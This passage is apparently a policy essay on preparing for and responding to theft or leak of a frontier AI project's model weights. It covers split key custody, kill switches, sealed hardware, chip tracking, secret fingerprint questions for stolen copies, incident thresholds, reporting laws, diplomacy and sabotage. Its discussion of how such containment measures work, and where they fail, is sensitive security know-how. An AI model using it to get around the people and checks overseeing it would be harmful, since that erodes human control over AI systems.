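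How well a public leak would check the power of the project's leaders depends on who has chips. If the leaders tried to seize power with 2 million chips, opponents running a copy of the model on a few rented servers could do little to stop them. A large company or a foreign government could do more, but might have other aims. A secret theft is an even weaker check, because it gives the same capabilities to a second powerful organisation but not to the public. If the theft were discovered, the project's leaders might also use it to justify emergency powers.

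There are safer ways to limit the project's power than a public release. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting several companies adapt and sell its models, limiting what it may legally do and requiring it to disclose its capabilities. They don't find these measures very reassuring, because leaders who already have enormous power could abandon them. A public copy of the weights would be harder to take back, but that also makes its harms hard to reverse.

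In a dispersed industry, several developers can already check one another, so a leak from one of them would do little to disperse power further. A leak from a single frontier project would do the most to disperse power, but also the most to help attackers, because no one else would have a comparable model.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey offers a way to weigh some of these benefits and harms together. The paper is about a developer's decision to publish weights, but much of its reasoning also applies to a leak. Commey starts by observing that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. An intelligence agency might steal a model, distil one or use a foreign one, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually has fewer options. Withholding may therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

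Commey treats the time each group needs to find a substitute as random, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. If a group's average wait is *w* years, the probability that it still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*w*). The paper's illustrative averages are 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders, so after one year 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start therefore adds more to what defenders have a year later than to what adversaries have.

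Publishing isn't necessarily better overall, however. Ordinary criminals often have no other way to get the model, so they gain almost its full value from a release. Capable adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries, and they gain more from its release even though they would have found a substitute four times as fast.

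Commey compares four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, a head start does best, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards, followed by keeping control and then publishing with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 44%, a head start in 31%, keeping control in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%.

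Those percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms. Keeping control is best in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on how wide the ranges are. The model also takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input, so it can't resolve disagreements about the risk of a pandemic or of losing control of AI.

A leak of the project's internal model would resemble the policy that does worst in Commey's baseline, since the copy might have few safeguards and defenders would get no head start. That head start can be valuable. If publication were a year away, the baseline figures imply a 70% chance that selected defenders would put protection in place before adversaries found a substitute. With slower defenders and much faster adversaries, the chance drops to 11%.

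Once a rival state has secretly stolen the weights, withholding them no longer keeps the capability from that state but still keeps it from defenders. In Commey's model, publishing the weights with safeguards is then better only if the help to defenders and other benefits outweigh the extra misuse and the harm from being unable to take the weights back. For an AI that might help terrorists make biological weapons, that harm could easily be too great. A project that suspects a theft has a stronger reason to give trusted defenders access than to publish the weights.

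A public release would change much more if it came from a single project than if it came from one of five developers. By the same formula, if people outside the single project would otherwise wait an average of 24 months for a comparable model, 61% of them would still lack one after a year. With an average wait of four months, as in the five-developer scenario, only 5% would. A leak from one of the five developers would therefore make little difference to attackers or defenders a year later, because almost all of them would have had a comparable model by then anyway.

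## Preparing for a theft and responding to one

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a project has to put most of its protective measures in place before a theft. These measures take time and money, and some reduce the lead that a single project exists to create.

### Dividing the key among the members

MacAskill's plan for an international project would give each of the nine founding members part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to unlock the weights. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. The plan relies on other security measures against outside thieves. It calls for splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", but the method for doing this with stored weights is decades old.

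The cryptographer Adi Shamir published it in 1979. It divides the key instead of the huge file. The project encrypts the weights with a secret number *k* and chooses a curve

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with random values for a₁ to a₅. The first member receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any six members can reconstruct it and find *k*, its value at x = 0. If the project does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, five members learn nothing, because their points fit every possible key equally well.

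Any four founders could block access by refusing to take part or losing their pieces. More awkwardly, 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the United States. Its allies could therefore unlock the weights without it, even though its 52% of the votes gives it a veto over major decisions. The project could prevent this by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the United States holds.

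Split custody doesn't protect weights in use, because an attacker who controls a server running the model doesn't need any piece of the key. If six governments had to approve every restart, a crash at night could stop work until they answered. The project would be tempted to leave the key on the servers or let automatic devices approve requests, in which case a thief would only have to fool the devices. Split custody works much better for backups and for models the project has decided not to run. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous to use, no single leader could quietly bring it back.

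MacAskill also wants kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all nine founders could use. These would not affect a stolen copy running elsewhere. If each founder could use the switches alone, and had a 2% chance per year of doing so wrongly or losing control of its switch to a hacker, the project would have a 17% chance per year of an unnecessary shutdown. Requiring two founders to act together would lower this to about 1%, if their mistakes were independent, but it would also slow down a necessary shutdown.

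### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

The project needs hardware that supports confidential computing to protect weights while they are in use. This hardware encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed-off part of the processor. Before the project sends the decryption key, it checks a cryptographic proof that the right software is running on a genuine chip. Someone who copies the files or the contents of memory gets only encrypted data, which is usable only on the approved machines.

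Major cloud companies and chipmakers already offer this technology, according to *AI Security Priorities*. But it depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. Most work so far has focused on running finished models. Training, where engineers constantly handle the weights, has less protection.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing itself. It would accept questions and return answers, with no operating system for an attacker to exploit and no command for copying the weights out. If someone tried to open it, it would erase its secrets.

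Leading firms estimate they would need 18 months to four years to develop protection against physical attacks by the most capable states. If they started at the beginning of 2027, the protection would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The complete module is probably several years from production. The engineering is harder for the hypothetical model because it needs 16 of Nvidia's newest chips. The project would have to seal all 16 into one large unit or encrypt the connections between smaller units.

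The module would run finished models but not train them, so researchers would still need another copy of the weights. It also wouldn't stop distillation, which uses only the model's answers. Sealed processors make a theft harder to investigate, because security staff can't look inside them to see what an intruder did.

### Giving others less reason to steal

Forethought's plan would share the project's benefits to make theft less attractive. It would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. A country that carried out cyberattacks against members would lose its share and the other benefits.

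China has about 17% of the world's population, so it would receive roughly 0.9% of the profits, or $9 billion a year if the project earned $1 trillion annually. The threat of losing this money is weaker if a theft might go undetected. A state that expected only one in four thefts to be discovered would find stealing worthwhile unless the benefits it could lose were worth more than four times what it could gain.

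Money alone is therefore unlikely to dissuade China. A promise that nobody will use AI against its sovereignty might persuade it more, but a government that doubts the promise has a reason to steal the weights in case it is broken. Sharing benefits should work better on smaller countries that might otherwise shelter a thief or buy a stolen copy. Sharing has no effect on terrorists. Wider access to the models also gives more people a chance to distil them.

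Threats are the other way to change a state's calculation. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national deterrence strategy as its top priority because the United States hasn't declared what it would do if a state stole a company's weights. It recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan and a deliberately vaguer public warning. American agencies can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it publicly is harder, so the plan has to cover cases in which the accused state denies responsibility. A public warning is also risky because it confirms how valuable the weights are and may suggest that they are vulnerable.

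### Narrowing the gap before a leak does

A leak does less damage if defenders have already used the same model. The project could give access first to the people who maintain important software, then to vetted companies and finally to the public with safeguards. Each stage would give people time to fix the flaws the model found, though attackers could also try to break in through any new account.

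Suppose the project gave the public access to each model 12 months after finishing it, but kept the weights on its own servers. Ordinary users would then be 12 months behind instead of 24. Criminals would remain further behind on tasks that the safeguards blocked. Staged release would therefore narrow the gap more for defenders than for attackers, as long as the safeguards worked and the project limited distillation.

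Governments can also limit what a thief does with the weights by tracking chips. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, records each change of owner and allows random audits. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to chips in large data centres. A late response may mean that the chip is running undeclared work.

Such a system could help expose a state that was secretly training a successor on 100,000 registered chips. It would be much less useful against a criminal group that openly rented 16 chips to run the stolen model, because the challenge shows only that a chip is busy. Controls built into the chips could do more, but they would not affect the ordinary chips that rivals already own. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months to develop, and a RAND finding that deployment may take several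 years.

A project that narrows its lead over rivals gives up some of its monopoly. MacAskill wants the project to be decisively ahead so that it can slow down at crucial moments, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier to get that control. A project only six months ahead would lose less in a theft, but it would also have much less time to slow down.

A project could ease this conflict by keeping its lead in chips and skilled staff instead of in a finished model. If it had 20 times as many chips as its nearest rival, it could wait to train its next model until it needed the model or had better security. Until then, there would be no weights from that model to steal. But the project would have to do without the model's benefits, and the rival could still steal the project's training methods. The rival might also suspect that the project had secretly trained the model.

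### Finding out what the thief has

The first sign of a theft may be an unexplained data transfer or a warning from an intelligence agency. The project then has to establish what was taken, and it may have little guidance. *AI Security Priorities* finds that existing response plans cover data leaks and privacy breaches but largely leave out model theft.

Investigators need to know which model the thief copied, whether the copy was encrypted and, if so, whether the thief also took the key. They also need to know whether the thief took the project's software or training methods, since either would shorten the time left to respond.

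A limit on outgoing data makes a theft easier to investigate because it caps how much could have been taken. An intruder using all of a 1-megabit-per-second connection for 30 days could have taken at most 324 gigabytes, or 11% of the hypothetical model. A fragment that size wouldn't run, although it might reveal something about the model's design.

After a theft, the project should assume that the intruder is still in the network. It has to replace passwords and keys, keep new models off the affected machines, and compare its own weights with a signed record to check whether the intruder altered them.

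Confirming a theft could take months, so the project should decide in advance how much suspicion justifies each step. A 10% chance of theft might be enough to tell the member governments and preserve evidence. At 50%, the project might move its work to clean machines and start emergency repairs outside the project. It could wait for 90% before publicly accusing anyone. Without such thresholds, officials may fail to act on their suspicions, as Dutch officials did with A. Q. Khan.

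### Telling governments and likely targets

A warning of a theft has to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, to report dangerous AI capabilities. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A project could use the same channel to report a theft. An international project would need a channel that reached every member government at once, or governments would disagree about who knew what.

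After a public release, there is no reason for secrecy, so the project should immediately publish what the model can do and which systems need protection first. After a secret theft, a public announcement would also alert the thief that the project knows about it. Power companies and hospitals still need to prepare, but the government can send them a list of urgent repairs without explaining where the list came from. That protects the investigation, though people may respond more slowly to an unexplained warning.

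The United States set a precedent for going public when it made accusations of distillation in September 2026, as *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports. Naming a culprit alerts other possible victims and helps prepare for sanctions. It also makes private talks harder, because the accused government then has to defend itself in public.

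### What developers must report by law

American state laws mostly don't require a developer to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

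New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed theft and accidental release of weights among the events that could require a report within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review. In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended definition of these events covers unauthorised access to weights only when it results in death or injury, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

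New York's final RAISE Act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow investigation would delay the report.

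The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what a theft requires. Developers who sign it promise an initial report within five days when their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights. Signing is voluntary, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

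A national project might fall outside all of these rules. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. States also have little power over federal projects. Whoever sets up the project should therefore write a duty to report theft into its founding law, with a deadline counted from reasonable suspicion of theft rather than proof of harm.

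### Making the stolen copy less useful

Most of a developer's usual emergency tools depend on control of the servers. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists blocking users, limiting how often they can use the model, disabling features and shutting the model down, and warns that little of this works once the weights are public. Shutting down the project's own service after a leak would mainly take the model away from honest users.

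Cloud companies can help by checking who rents enough chips to run the model and by refusing to host it. They could recognise an exact copy from the file's fingerprint, but a thief can change that fingerprint by compressing or fine-tuning the model. The project should therefore keep a secret set of test questions to which its model gives unusual answers. A cloud company could ask a suspected copy these questions, though heavy retraining might hide the match. These measures would slow down criminals and small companies, especially in the first weeks after a public release, but not a state that can run the model in its own data centres.

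Chip suppliers matter more if the thief is a state. Stopping deliveries would limit how many chips the state could add and slow its work on a successor to the stolen model, but the state would keep the chips it already has, which could run a million agents. The benefit would take months to appear, and the state might retaliate by restricting something the project's suppliers need.

Unlike most victims of theft, the project also still has what was stolen, so it can run its own copy of the model on important software to predict which flaws the stolen copy will find. With 20 times as many chips as the thief, the project could do in one week a search that would take the thief 20 weeks. It should start with flaws that people can patch quickly on machines connected to the internet, since installing patches takes much longer than writing them.

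Outside defenders need access too, and the project has to arrange it beforehand so that safeguards don't block them, as happened in the Hugging Face incident that Commey describes. Many hospitals and power companies would probably worry about sending evidence to a government project. Confidential computing could reassure them, because it can also prevent the project's staff from seeing what a user submits.

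Defenders could run the model themselves if the weights were leaked publicly, though many would lack the chips or skills. After a secret theft, they could use the model only through the project's own servers.

### Talking to whoever holds the weights

Hastings-Woodhouse calls for an emergency plan for theft by a well-resourced state, including crisis diplomacy with whoever has the weights. The plan would be about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. A separate body would write it, because the people building the model might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

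Barnett and Scher list a suitable emergency plan, for both AI projects and the US government, as a particularly important open question, and their paper doesn't provide one. It is more specific about another crisis, in which the United States pauses its project because of an imminent danger. The government would tell China about the pause, offer evidence of the danger (verifiable by China, if possible), and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty. Much of this would also be a suitable response to a theft.

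Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief lacks a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution. Negotiators would therefore have to offer other reasons. The project could ask the holder to protect its copy, keep it from other groups and postpone any critical attempt. In return, the project could share what it knows about the model's dangerous flaws and might help to secure the copy, much as the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union during the 1990s. But a better-protected copy would also be harder for American intelligence to monitor.

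A government that stole the weights would probably deny having them. It and the developer's government could avoid the question by agreeing on how to protect all advanced models, without mentioning where any of them came from. Negotiating with criminals would achieve less, because a gang that accepts a ransom can keep a copy. After a public release, there is no single holder to negotiate with, so diplomacy would have to focus on governments with enough chips to build a successor.

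### Sabotage as a response

Some strategists propose that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. *Against racing to AGI* examines this proposal, which is called mutual assured AI malfunction. States would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether cyberattacks would work against a large project with a government's support. If they wouldn't, deterrence would depend on missiles, and an attack could lead to nuclear war. The proposal's advocates answer that missiles are unlikely to be needed. That is more plausible while data centres remain vulnerable to hackers, but the argument would be weaker if a project reached SL5.

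A finished model is also a worse target for sabotage than a training run, because the thief can keep spare copies. If the thief kept five copies in different places and an attack had an independent 80% chance of destroying each one, it would have a 33% chance of destroying them all. The operation could fail because of a single surviving copy, such as one on a drive in a safe. Attacks on data centres could still reduce the number of agents the thief ran, or delay a successor. They might be justified to stop a critical attempt that seemed about to start, but as punishment for theft they would risk a war without recovering the weights. After a public release, attacks would lose most of even these limited benefits, because nobody can attack every computer that holds a copy.

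### Whether to pause, continue or speed up

After a secret theft, the best reason to pause development is that the intruder may still be in the network. If the project finishes a better model there, the thief may steal that one too. A short pause sets the project back much less than a second theft would. If the thief improves the stolen model at half the project's usual speed, a 30-day pause shortens the project's lead by about 15 days.

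A long pause is harder to justify, because the thief could catch up. Barnett and Scher argue that the United States could pause alone only if its lead was large enough, and that otherwise China would have to pause too. After a theft, the size of that lead depends less on the models than on how fast each side can build a successor. A project with 20 times as many chips as the thief might still have time for a pause, but it should offer one as part of the talks instead of pausing without getting anything in return.

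If the evidence of theft is weak, continuing on clean machines makes more sense than stopping everything. The project would lose some speed during the move, but it would avoid a long halt over what might be a false alarm. Speeding up could restore the lead, which will tempt leaders who think a rival is close, but it would also make mistakes more likely and encourage the rival to hurry. Speeding up also accomplishes little until the project has removed the intruder.

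A public release changes the case for pausing, continuing or speeding up the training of new models. Pausing would free chips and experts for emergency repairs when defenders needed them most. But several countries would have the model, so a long pause by one of them would do little unless the others with large data centres joined. Continuing makes sense if the next model would mainly help defenders and the project can keep it secure. Speeding up is the hardest to justify, because a second leak would add new dangers while people were still dealing with the first.

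In most cases, the project should stop training briefly, use its spare chips for defence and resume only on clean machines. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a board of technical experts should be able to order a halt, and that restarting might need a supermajority. Elected leaders and diplomats would decide what to offer the other side.

A developer competing with four others would have fewer options. It could hardly pause alone, and if its lead were four months, talks or chip restrictions that took six months to arrange would come too late to matter much.

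### Judging whether a project is ready

An assessor can learn more from evidence that people have practised responding to a theft than from the response plan. *AI Security Priorities* recommends exercises that simulate model theft, partly to find out who has the authority to take disruptive steps.

| Question for the project | Evidence that it is ready |
|---|---|
| Who can stop training or disconnect a data centre tonight? | Named people and deputies who have done it in an exercise |
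| How soon would every member government hear of a suspected theft? | A time measured in an unannounced drill |
| How would investigators work out what the thief took? | Records of outgoing data on a separate system that an intruder can't change |
| Where would work continue if the main network was unsafe? | Clean machines and a successful trial move |
| Which defenders would get the model first? | Working accounts and a version that accepts real attack data |
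| Who would contact a rival government, and what would they offer? | A tested channel and an opening offer that leaders have approved |
| What would have to happen before training resumed? | Written conditions and a vote by people who don't build the model |

A plan would probably not work in practice if it depends on hardware that nobody has built yet, or if its main response to a leak is to close accounts and ask websites to delete the file. Another bad sign is a rule against warning the member governments until investigators are certain. The assessor should also ask what the project changed after its last exercise. If it changed nothing, the exercise was probably too easy or the project ignored the results.
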